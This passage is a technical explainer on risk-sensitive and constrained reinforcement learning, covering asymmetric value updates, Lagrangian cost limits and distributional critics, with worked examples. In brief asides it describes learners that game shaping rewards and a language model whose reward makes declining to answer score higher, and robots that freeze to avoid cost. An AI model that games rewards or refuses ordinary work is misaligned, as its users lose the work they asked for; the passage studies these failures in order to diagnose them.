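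The two measures respond differently to the size of the stakes. If the coin pays ±0.1, exponential utility with β = −1 values it at −0.005. If it pays ±10, the value is −9.3, close to the worst case of −10. The expectile is always −κ times the stake. Multiplying all rewards by 10 therefore makes a learner with exponential utility much more cautious, unless the engineer also divides β by 10. The same change leaves the meaning of κ unaffected.

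Exponential utility is also hard to learn from experience. The logarithm is taken after averaging, so a single observed outcome does not give an unbiased estimate. This problem led Mihatsch and Neuneier to their rule. Delétang and colleagues say that this rule has no formal correspondence to exponential utility. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) nevertheless places both in one family, in which a function transforms the gap between each outcome and a reference value. The two statements are compatible because the function is two straight lines for the rule and an exponential curve for exponential utility, and no single κ matches a given β for every gamble.

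### Experiments with uneven weights

Delétang and colleagues tested a smoother version of the rule. Their weight on a surprise δ is 2/(1 + exp(−βδ)), so it depends on the size of the surprise as well as its sign. At β = −0.8, surprises of +1 and −1 get weights of 0.62 and 1.38, while surprises of +3 and −3 get 0.17 and 1.83. They proved that if the values the critic learns from are normally distributed, the rule converges to exactly the exponential-utility value. With uniformly distributed values it converged to a different value, though a higher β still gave a higher estimate.

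They then trained agents in a small grid world at five settings of β from −0.8 to 0.8. An agent had 25 steps to reach a pill that gave a reward of +1, and each step in water gave −1. Wind pushed the agent one square in a random direction on half of all steps. Over 1,000 test episodes per agent, agents with higher β spent a steadily larger share of their time in the water. The most cautious agent took the longest path, away from the water, and the risk-seeking ones took the shortest, beside it. The neutral agent had the highest average return. The agent at β = −0.8 entered the water least but sometimes failed to reach the pill, which lowered its return slightly.

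In a second test, agents chose 20 times between a fixed payoff and a random one. The cautious agents mostly accepted a lower fixed payoff to avoid the gamble, as expected. They also chose almost at random over a wide range of payoffs, which Delétang and colleagues could not fully explain.

Researchers also use uneven weights to describe how people learn. Shen and colleagues found that a risk-sensitive learner fitted people's choices in an investment task significantly better than a risk-neutral one. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a model of a task in which people choose among three options and each choice pays 0 or 1. The model has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, the value of an option that pays 70% of the time would settle at about 0.44. Greater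 sensitivity to losses lowers the value of every uncertain option in such a task, but it doesn't change which one is best, because they all have the same two payoffs.

### Telling caution from a changed task

The most direct check is to compare routes whose outcomes are certain. Risk aversion should not change how these routes rank, so if the asymmetry reverses their order, it has changed the task. A designer can make the comparison on paper with a direct route, a detour and a loop that returns to its start. Without discounting, shaping should add nothing to the loop's total reward and the same amount to the totals of the other two.

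Switching off the randomness after training is not an adequate substitute for retraining without it. When Delétang and colleagues turned off the wind, the differences between their agents' paths became even clearer, because each agent still followed the policy it had learned in the wind. Even if the designer retrains without wind, a critic that learns the value of states can fail to distinguish random exploration from risk.

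Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting both returns. If the shaped return rises while the true return stalls or falls, the learner is probably collecting the shaping reward for its own sake. When gains and losses are weighted unequally, the designer needs both the average true return and the rate of bad outcomes, because deliberate caution may lower the average return but should make bad outcomes rarer or milder.

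A trained policy's behaviour alone is weak evidence of whether the reward is flawed. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out that judging a reward by the behaviour it produces mixes up flaws in the reward with flaws in the training algorithm. A robot may never take a detour because the reward penalises moving away from the goal, or because it never found the detour during training. Calculating the detour's return by hand shows whether the reward is to blame. Engineers who put extra weight on a language model's wrong answers need to do the same check to see whether declining to answer now scores higher than an answer they would have wanted.

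## Replacing a fixed penalty with a constraint

An engineer who uses a fixed penalty chooses its size and then finds out how often the unwanted event happens. In many tasks, the engineer knows the acceptable frequency but not the penalty that would achieve it. A constraint lets the engineer set a limit on the average cost, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty to bring the policy within that limit.

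### The constrained problem and its price

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a reinforcement learning task with a second signal. At each step the environment gives a reward r and, separately, a cost c, for instance 1 if the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The learner has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the cost limit. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

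The usual way to solve this problem is to combine the two quantities into a *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to maximise L and the Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, to minimise it. When the cost is above the limit, raising λ reduces L, so λ rises. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls. For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that is best for an ordinary task with reward r − λc. λ is therefore a penalty per unit of cost that is learned during training.

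Suppose a delivery robot can drive in three ways:

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | 82 | 40 | −80 |
| Medium | 80 | 25 | 72.5 | 55 | 5 |
| Slow | 40 | 5 | 38.5 | 35 | 25 |

With a cost limit of 25, the medium policy is the right one, and any λ between 0.57 and 2 selects it. With a limit of 40, the robot can do better by driving fast in three episodes out of seven and at medium speed in the rest, which gives an average cost of exactly 40 and an average return of about 88.6. The extra 15 units of cost raise the return by 8.6, or 0.57 per unit, which is also the λ at which the fast and medium policies score the same. The correct λ is therefore the return per unit of cost that the engineer would gain by relaxing the limit slightly.

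In theory, solving the problem through λ gives as good a result as solving it directly. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) cites a proof of this, but also a warning that finding the right λ can be as hard as the learning task itself. Most algorithms therefore adjust λ while they train the policy.

### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

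The most common of these algorithms is *PPO-Lagrangian*, which adds a cost limit to PPO. Engineers have used the same approach on real robots and, under the name Safe RLHF, on language models. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and record rewards and costs separately.
2. Calculate the average total cost per episode.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit)), where η is its learning rate.
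4. Use one critic for rewards and another for costs to estimate two advantages for each action, A_reward and A_cost.
5. Update the policy with the combined advantage (A_reward − λA_cost)/(1 + λ), and train both critics on the new data.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use separate critics for reward and cost because λ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date after every change. They divide the policy update by 1 + λ because a large λ would otherwise make it too large. They compare the limit with the undiscounted total cost of an episode, although the formal definition of a CMDP usually discounts costs.

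SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for an open-source library of these algorithms, has an example with a starting λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035, a measured cost of 50 and a limit of 25. With plain gradient ascent, the new multiplier is

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

Suppose an action has A_reward = 1 and A_cost = 2, so it earns more reward than the baseline but causes more cost. The update lowers its combined advantage from 0.997 to (1 − 0.876 × 2)/1.876, or about −0.40, so PPO now makes the action less likely.

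The library itself updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, however far the cost is above the limit. In this example λ would rise only to about 0.036, and the combined advantage would still be about 0.90. Two programs with the same settings can therefore enforce a limit at very different speeds.

The starting value of λ and its learning rate both matter. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the OmniSafe library, warns that large values can lead to low reward and small values to violations of the limit.

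### Why λ overshoots

The update adds up all past differences between the cost and the limit, so λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly.

Suppose λ starts at 0, the limit is 25 and the cost in successive rounds is 50, 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25. The excesses add up to 75, so with η = 0.035, λ reaches 2.625 just as the cost reaches the limit. If 1.5 would have been enough to hold the cost there, the policy is now too cautious. λ falls only while the cost is below the limit, and at a cost of 20 it takes six or seven rounds to return to 1.5. By then the policy may have become less cautious again, and the cycle repeats.

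Control engineers call this *integral control*. Stooke and colleagues point out that a lag of a quarter of a cycle between cost and λ is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. In their experiments, raising the learning rate for λ made the oscillations smaller and shorter, but raising it too far reduced the return, because λ then jumped between extremes and the policy had little chance to learn from rewards in between.

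The lag may not be the only cause. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, also point to inaccurate cost estimates early in training and the irregular shape of the Lagrangian, which can pull the policy towards actions with both high reward and high cost. In their tests, adding a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost made λ much steadier, but it did not consistently improve SAC. They attribute the difference to their diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct good actions in one state, whereas SAC's usual policy spreads its choices around a single action.

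### Adding terms to the update

Stooke and colleagues replaced the standard update with a PID controller, a common device in industrial control that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The sum can't fall below zero. In the example above, a proportional term with K_P = 0.02 would add 0.5 to λ in the first round and nothing once the cost reached the limit, so that part of the penalty would disappear immediately. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the limit, and adds nothing otherwise.

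The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. In all four environments examined closely, adding the proportional term reduced total violations during training over a wide range of K_I. In one of the harder tasks, the derivative term also prevented the cost from overshooting the limit.

Later evidence is less clear. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a successor to Safety Gym and compared algorithms at a cost limit of 25. On six tasks that limit a robot's speed, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower cost and 45% lower reward than ordinary PPO. They found that the PID version spent less of its training far above the limit. But its average cost exceeded the limit on 11 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian, so smoother training evidently does not ensure that the policy ends up within the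 limit.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a newer method called active disturbance rejection control. It adds an observer that estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than λ, such as noise or changes in the policy, and corrects λ for them. The algorithm also starts with a temporary limit equal to the current cost and tightens it gradually. If the cost starts at 75 and is not yet changing, a final limit of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1 per round give a temporary limit of about 62 after 10 rounds and 35 after 30.

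They measured how much of the training each method spent above the limit on two tasks. With PPO, the results were:

| Update for λ | CarPush: training above limit | CarPush: average cost | RacecarGoal: training above limit | RacecarGoal: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68% | 43 | 81% | 54 |
| PID | 62% | 34 | 72% | 49 |
| ADRC | 42% | 29 | 47% | 30 |

Across four algorithms, ADRC still exceeded the limit in 29% to 71% of training, so it would not make learning safe on a fragile machine. In a separate test on RacecarGoal with PPO, removing the gradual tightening of the limit raised the share of training over the limit from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the tightening schedule, which an engineer could add to a simpler update. The schedule resembles the rising collision penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed, except that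 it changes the limit and the penalty adjusts in response.

### A separate price for each state

All these methods use one λ for the whole task. A robot can keep its average cost under the limit by being very careful in open space, where care achieves little, and still take risks next to an obstacle. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network that gives each state x its own multiplier λ(x), based on the policy's expected cost from that state onwards.

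Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single λ. Raising the multiplier next to an obstacle also raises it in similar but safe states, and later training can erase a multiplier that is still needed. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the square of the expected cost, which responds to violations immediately, before the network has adjusted. They also calculated the value each multiplier should have after an update and trained the network to match it, which limits unwanted changes to the multipliers of neighbouring states.

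They tested the method with SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per task. It achieved the best overall combination of return and cost among the algorithms they compared, and it oscillated less than an earlier multiplier network. The multipliers around obstacles rose when the robot moved faster, as expected, since a faster robot takes longer to brake. The method still doesn't guarantee safety in every state. The expected costs are learned estimates, the experiments allowed an expected cost of 0.1 per state to avoid excessive caution, and the proof of convergence assumes a much simpler optimisation problem than training a neural network.

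### A comparison over 2,480 training runs

Spoor and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the basic methods, in a study revised in March 2026, using eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a simple robot circles an area, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a simulated hopper, walker, half-cheetah or ant runs forward under a speed limit.

For each of the 8 tasks, they first trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10 and plotted the returns against the costs. They used these plots to choose the best fixed λ for each of two cost limits. For each limit, they then trained new policies with λ fixed at that value, with λ updated by plain gradient ascent, and with λ updated by a PID controller. They ran every setting 10 times, for 35 million steps each, which gives 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. Results are averages over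 the last 5% of training.

The best fixed λ varied by a factor of more than 100:

| Task | Limits | Best λ at the lower limit | Best λ at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 4.67 | 2.31 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 7.95 | 4.33 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker | 25 and 400 | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 and 400 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
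| Ant | 25 and 400 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

These values are comparable across tasks only because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the updates so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. Stooke and colleagues proposed this rescaling because λ otherwise depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the correct λ by 10, so copying a value from another task makes little sense without rescaling. With rescaling, 1 is a reasonable starting point, and 14 of the 16 values above lie between 0.5 and 5.

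No method was best throughout. The next table covers the 16 combinations of task and limit.

| Method | Average cost above the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit | Largest overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed λ | 7 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 27% |
| Gradient ascent | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 11% |
| PID | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 175% |

On the Goal task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. In total, 18 of the 48 average costs were above the limit, nine of them by less than 8%.

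The fixed values of λ performed worse than one might expect after an extensive search. On the Circle task, the λ chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of only 4.75 when the researchers retrained with it. They attribute such gaps to the smoothing of their curves, and the results also varied a lot between runs. Where cost changes steeply with λ, a small error in λ is enough to miss the limit by a wide margin.

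The PID results are weak evidence against PID control in general because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The largest overrun was on the Goal task, where the cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, and a constant excess of 17.5 would raise λ from its starting value of 1 to only about 4, below the best fixed value of 4.67. The controller was probably too slow for this task, and a higher K_I might have reduced the overrun considerably.

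### What a limit on average cost does not promise

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost even if some episodes far exceed it. For example, if the limit is 25, a policy meets it exactly when 24 episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 625. An engineer who cares mainly about such high-cost episodes can limit the conditional value at risk of the cost instead of its average.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) shows that a policy with a lower average cost can still exceed its budget more often. The paper's policies adapt to new tasks from the history of previous episodes, without changing the network's weights. One version also adjusts, between episodes, a multiplier that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. On a half-cheetah task, this version had a lower average cost than the version without a multiplier,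 but exceeded its budget in 15.8% of episodes instead of 12.3%, though its typical overrun was about 13 instead of 20. On an ant task, the share of episodes over budget fell from 35.6% to 18.4% with the multiplier, but the typical overrun doubled from about 6 to 12. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how often a policy exceeds its budget and by how much.

The limit also applies to the finished policy, not to training. The algorithm raises λ only after it measures too much cost, so the policy exceeds the limit before the penalty increases. These violations are harmless in simulation, but a policy trained there meets the limit only in conditions similar to the simulated ones.

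Spoor and colleagues note that a method can meet the limit on average over several training runs and still produce individual policies that violate it. An engineer deploys only one of these policies, so that policy needs its own test over many episodes.

Other methods try to keep the robot within a set of safe states at every step. Cheng and colleagues describe these methods as more stable but often too conservative, because the largest safe set is usually unknown, so the learner must use a smaller estimate.

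### Choosing a limit

The limit should be based on how much cost the application can tolerate, and benchmark values are a poor guide to this. For example, if each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps allows contact for 2.5% of the time, which would be acceptable on few real machines.

The engineer also needs to define the cost so that equal totals are equally bad. If a light touch and a violent crash both have a cost of 1, the policy can replace a touch with a crash and stay within the limit. Separate costs with separate limits prevent this, but each extra limit adds another multiplier to tune.

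Very rare events make λ as noisy as they make returns under a large fixed penalty. If the limit is one crash per 100,000 trips and each batch contains 20 trips, a batch without a crash lowers λ by η times the limit, while a batch with one crash raises it by about 5,000 times that amount. The constraint can instead limit a more frequent warning sign, such as passing within half a metre of an obstacle, which the algorithm can estimate from fewer trips. The engineer then has to check separately that reducing near misses also reduces crashes.

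A run without the constraint shows whether the limit matters. If the unconstrained policy's cost is already below the limit, λ will fall to zero. A few runs at different limits then show how much return is lost with each reduction in cost. On the Circle task, Spoor and colleagues found that return fell steeply once the cost dropped below about 20, while allowing more cost above that level added little return. For the hopper, the curve of return against cost was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again beyond that. They recommend testing algorithms at limits in both steep and flat regions, for example 20 and 150 for the Circle task.

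Because results vary between runs, training with a stricter limit than the application needs can help. Spoor and colleagues suggest this but don't test it. The margin could reflect how much costs vary across several runs. If they typically differ by 5, training with a limit of 15 leaves more room below a true limit of 25 than training with a limit of 20.

Tracking λ during training helps diagnose problems. If λ keeps rising while the cost stays above the limit, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the learner may not have found a policy that meets it. Capping λ prevents the penalty from growing indefinitely, but once λ reaches the cap, the algorithm no longer enforces the limit. If λ is near zero and both cost and return are low, something other than the constraint is probably holding the policy back. In one test by Ji and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian had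 no cost but earned only 5% of the reward of an unconstrained robot. Like the frozen cars in GPUDrive, it may have learned to avoid hazards by hardly moving. A falling λ does not necessarily restore the exploration it needs to recover.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

A fixed penalty of the right size gives the same best policy as the constraint, except when the solution mixes several policies. It is also simpler, because it needs no second critic and has no λ that can oscillate.

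A fixed penalty suits costs that are naturally measured in the same units as the reward. A warehouse operator who knows the price of electricity and the value of a delivery can subtract the energy cost from the delivery's value, and has no reason to limit energy use separately. A fixed penalty is also adequate if the engineer can train several policies and choose one whose measured cost is acceptable, as long as the task and the rest of the reward stay the same.

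A constraint is more useful when the requirement is a quantity, such as a maximum number of contacts per hour, or when the reward changes often during development. If an engineer doubles the reward for speed, a fixed penalty becomes half as strong relative to it, whereas a learned multiplier λ can rise to compensate. A learned λ can also adapt to new tasks. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, adjusting λ during use gave a lower average cost in four of five environments than a fixed value chosen on the training tasks.

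An engineer can also train with a constraint first, then use the average λ from late in that run as a fixed penalty in a second run. This avoids searching over many values, but the engineer still has to check that the second policy's cost stays within the limit. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, even policies trained with carefully chosen fixed values exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 cases.

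## Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to predict how likely each return is, not only the average. Most engineers who use it want higher scores rather than more cautious behavior, and their policies still choose the action with the highest average return. The extra information makes a learner risk-averse only if the policy uses it to choose actions.

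### The Bellman equation without the averages

Critics learn from the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of an action to the value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = E[R] + γE[Q(S′, A′)]

R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the next action, all of which may be random. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning algorithm on a version without the averages:

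Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

Z is the return, a random quantity whose average is Q, and =ᴰ means both sides have the same distribution. Suppose a step earns +1 and leads to a state from which the return is +10 with 90% probability and −10 with 10% probability. At γ = 0.99, discounting both returns and adding the reward gives +10.9 with 90% probability and −8.9 with 10% probability. The average is 8.92, as in the ordinary equation. If the step can lead to several states, the critic mixes their return distributions, weighted by the probability of reaching each state.

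The predicted spread of returns reflects randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. It doesn't include uncertainty from the critic's limited training, so a narrow spread in an unfamiliar situation is not evidence of safety.

For a fixed policy, repeating this update brings any initial guess steadily closer to the true distribution. Bellemare and colleagues proved that this can fail while the policy is still changing. If one action always returns 0 and another returns +1 or −1 with equal probability, a learner that compares only averages may keep switching between them. Its predicted spread then keeps changing, even though its estimate of the average stays correct.

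### Bins, quantiles and a quantile input

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so each method approximates it. The three best-known methods extend DQN (deep Q-network), which uses a neural network to estimate Q and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

*C51*, the algorithm Bellemare and colleagues introduced, uses 51 fixed returns, or bins, and learns a probability for each. In their Atari experiments the bins ran from −10 to +10 in steps of 0.4. Updated returns rarely land exactly on a bin, so the algorithm divides their probability between the two nearest ones. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, a return of 2.0 becomes 2.98. C51 gives 55% of that return's probability to the bin at 2.8 and 45% to the one at 3.2, which keeps the average at 2.98. It then trains the network to match the resulting probabilities, as if it were classifying returns into 51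 categories.

The engineer has to choose the range of returns in advance, and C51 moves any return outside it to the nearest end. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) trains one large critic on many tasks. It rescales each task's rewards by an estimate of the highest return found so far, so that the returns from all the tasks fit the same bins.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced *QR-DQN*, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With five quantiles, the network predicts the returns at the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% levels, and each stands for a fifth of all outcomes. The update for the quantile θ at level τ is

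θ ← θ − α(1 − τ) if the outcome is below θ

θ ← θ + ατ otherwise

where α is the learning rate. For the 10% quantile, an outcome below the estimate moves it down with weight 0.9, and any other outcome moves it up with weight 0.1. If 20% of outcomes lie below the estimate, the downward moves outweigh the upward ones and it falls. If only 5% do, it rises. It settles at the share p for which 0.9p = 0.1(1 − p), which is 10%.

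The size of each move doesn't depend on how far the outcome is from the estimate. With an estimate of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, an outcome of −5 lowers the estimate to 1.91, and so does an outcome of −5,000. In this respect the update differs from weighting surprises unevenly, which leads to an expectile.

During training, the "outcome" is usually the reward plus a discounted quantile from the next state, rather than a complete return. QR-DQN learns 200 quantiles and compares each one with the outcomes based on all 200 from the next state, which makes 40,000 comparisons per step of experience. Its most successful version makes smaller updates when a quantile is close to the outcome it is compared with.

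*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduces *IQN*, which gives the network the quantile level as an input. The same network can then predict the return at any level, such as 10% or 10.5%. Training draws new levels at random for each update, and eight at a time were enough for most of the long-term benefit. The table shows the reported scores on 57 Atari games, as a percentage of a human baseline.

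| Method | What the network predicts for each action | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | The average return | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | The probabilities of 51 fixed returns | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | The returns at 200 fixed quantile levels | 864% | 193% |
| IQN | The return at any quantile level | 1,019% | 218% |

The medians are the better guide, because a few games can dominate the mean. Bellemare and colleagues corrected C51's mean score from 1,010% to 701% after finding that some episodes of a single game had run too long, but the median stayed at 178%.

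### Acting on the mean

All four methods in the table choose actions by their average return, so none of the scores come from a risk-averse policy. C51 calculates this average from its probabilities, and the quantile methods average their quantiles. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) notes that much of the theory guaranteeing that such methods will learn good policies requires them to choose actions this way. Learners with a separate policy network often rely on the average too. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a version of SAC trains its critic on the whole distribution but updates its policy using only the mean.

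Suppose one action always returns 5, and another returns +10 90% of the time and −35 10% of the time. The second has the higher average, 5.5, so a policy that maximizes average return chooses it, even if the critic has learned the 10% chance of −35 perfectly. The critic also doesn't add a penalty or enlarge an existing one.

The policy becomes risk-averse if it ranks actions by their lower quantiles, as some controllers for legged robots do, or by conditional value at risk. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts QR-DQN to a wider set of objectives. The learner adds the reward collected so far to the return still to come, applies a chosen function to the total, and picks the action with the highest average result. A function that falls steeply for totals below zero would make the learner avoid ending with a loss.

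Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues tested several attitudes to risk with IQN on six Atari games, judging all of them by average score. Two risk-averse versions did much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, though the more cautious of the two did somewhat worse on two other games. A risk-seeking version did significantly worse on three of the six. They could not fully explain why caution helped, but suggested that it keeps an agent alive longer, which in many games also earns more points. Caution may not bring the same benefit in tasks where survival earns nothing.

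### Why it raises scores

These methods can help even when the policy uses only the average return. This is surprising because, with an exact table of values, learning the distribution would give the same averages and therefore the same actions. Bellemare and colleagues concluded that the distribution matters when the critic is an approximation, such as a neural network, and suggested several reasons.

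One possible explanation for C51's improved performance is that the network learns from more detailed information. In a Space Invaders example, firing too early would eventually lose the game. C51 predicted a substantial probability of a zero return for the actions that fired, and kept it separate from the high returns that came with survival. A single average would have described neither outcome. DeepMind (2017) attributed much of the improvement to the agent's ability to model its own randomness. Predicting many features of the return may also teach the network more useful ways to represent a state.

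Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues tried to test this by training IQN with one random quantile level per update instead of many. If the gains came only from the extra predictions in each update, performance should have fallen to about DQN's level. Learning was slower at first, but the final scores were about three times as high as DQN's. The result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the level changes randomly with each update and the network still has to learn the whole distribution over training.

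Another possible reason is the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. DQN treats value prediction as regression, while C51 treats it as classification, which tends to work well with large neural networks. Some early evidence came from a version of C51 with only two bins, one at each end of the range. It learns a single probability, which contains no more information than an average, yet it beat DQN in three of five games. The 51-bin version beat DQN in all five.

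*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested the loss on a much larger scale. Its main method, HL-Gauss, takes the same single target as an ordinary critic, spreads it over about six neighbouring bins using a bell curve of fixed width, and trains the network to predict the bin probabilities. Compared with squared error, this improved performance by about 30% on individual Atari games with one type of large network, by 67% on robotic manipulation and by 40% on a word-guessing game. When one network learned many Atari games, scores were 1.8 to 2.1 times as high. The paper attributes the gains mainly to better handling of noisy targets and of targets that keep changing as the critic learns.

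These results show that classification can help a great deal even when the critic doesn't learn the full distribution of returns. A critic with bins therefore isn't necessarily a risk model. With HL-Gauss, the width of the predicted distribution depends partly on the bell curve the engineer chose, and it doesn't reflect randomness beyond the next step. An engineer using the lower tail has to check that the training targets contain the next state's whole distribution.

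However, a better-behaved loss probably doesn't fully explain C51's performance. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concludes that it can't, and QR-DQN beats C51 without using classification. QR-DQN's lead over DQN is harder to interpret, because Dabney, Rowland and colleagues changed the optimiser as well as the loss and the network's output.

*The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) proves that some distributional algorithms have better error guarantees when the best policy incurs little cost. If the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.01, its variance can be at most about 0.01, so these algorithms can take advantage of having less noise to average out. The main error term in such guarantees typically grows with the square root of the lowest achievable cost, so it is a tenth as large when that cost is 0.01 as when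 it is 1. If even the best policy is costly, the guarantee is no better than the standard one. The proof covers algorithms designed for the purpose, so it is weaker evidence about why C51 does well on Atari.

The three explanations are compatible, and their importance may vary between tasks. An engineer who only wants a higher average return can reasonably try a classification loss first. Learning the true spread of returns is necessary when the policy or a safety check will use it.

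### Balloons and blood pressure

Quantile critics have also worked on physical systems. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, cite high-altitude balloon navigation and robotic manipulation as examples. *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes the balloon work, which was done with Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons. The balloons had no engines and steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in a useful direction. The learned controller kept them near a target location in several parts of the world, including during a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, and outperformed Loon's previous controller. Those flights tested the whole system, so they don't show how much the quantiles contributed.

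In medicine, two treatments can have the same average benefit but very different risks for individual patients. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, applied a method based on C51 to a case study of high blood pressure in US adults. They grouped patients by cardiovascular risk and trained a treatment policy for each patient. In each group, the patient with the highest expected return became the reference. Further training penalised differences between the predicted distributions of similar patients and moved the others closer to the reference.

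Chen and Marrero found that learning the whole distribution of returns gave patients more quality-adjusted life years (which combine length and quality of life) and more consistent results than other reinforcement learning methods. The policy still chooses the treatment with the highest average return. The method makes outcomes more similar between patients, but doesn't necessarily protect any one patient from a rare, severe side effect.

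### Checking a learned tail

An engineer should compare a critic's lower quantiles with complete returns from new episodes before relying on them. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues did this in a small grid world with random movements. They recorded the returns of 1,000 episodes under a fixed policy, then trained a critic with 32 quantiles on 10,000 episodes of the same policy. The predicted distribution at the starting state moved closer to the recorded one as training continued.

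The same test works for a trained robot in simulation. The engineer freezes the policy, runs it many times from the same state and first action, and calculates each return with the discount factor used in training. About 10% of the returns should fall below the predicted 10% quantile. In 1,000 episodes, a count of about 80 to 120 is consistent with a correct prediction. If 200 returns fall below the quantile, the critic underestimates the risk of low returns. The engineer should repeat the test from several states, including some close to danger, because a critic that is accurate at the start of an episode can still be wrong just before a collision.

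Extreme quantiles are the hardest to check and to learn. The table shows the precision of quantile estimates from 1,000 episodes, assuming normally distributed returns.

| Quantile level | Returns expected below it | Typical error, in standard deviations of the return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.30 |

At the 0.1% level, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 returns falls below the true quantile. Outcomes are also sparse in the tail, so a small error in the estimated probability causes a large error in the return. Cheng and Zhang point out that adding quantiles moves the outermost levels closer to 0% and 100%, where this problem is worst. Each quantile also makes up a smaller share of the total, so the average error can be low even if the tail is wrong.

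Rare, large penalties can disappear from a quantile critic. With 200 quantiles, the lowest is at the 0.25% level. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, which returns −10,000, and otherwise returns 5. The true average is about −5, but all 200 quantiles equal 5, so the critic's average is also 5. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the crash's probability is still below the lowest quantile level. The crash can affect the critic's estimates only in states where it has become more likely, which may be too late to avoid it.

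C51, by contrast, treats the return of −10,000 as −10 if its range is −10 to +10. Extending the range to −10,000 puts the 51 bins about 200 apart, so moving just half a percentage point of probability between neighbouring bins changes the average return by 1. For such rare events, a separate estimate of the crash probability is probably more reliable than the tail of either critic.

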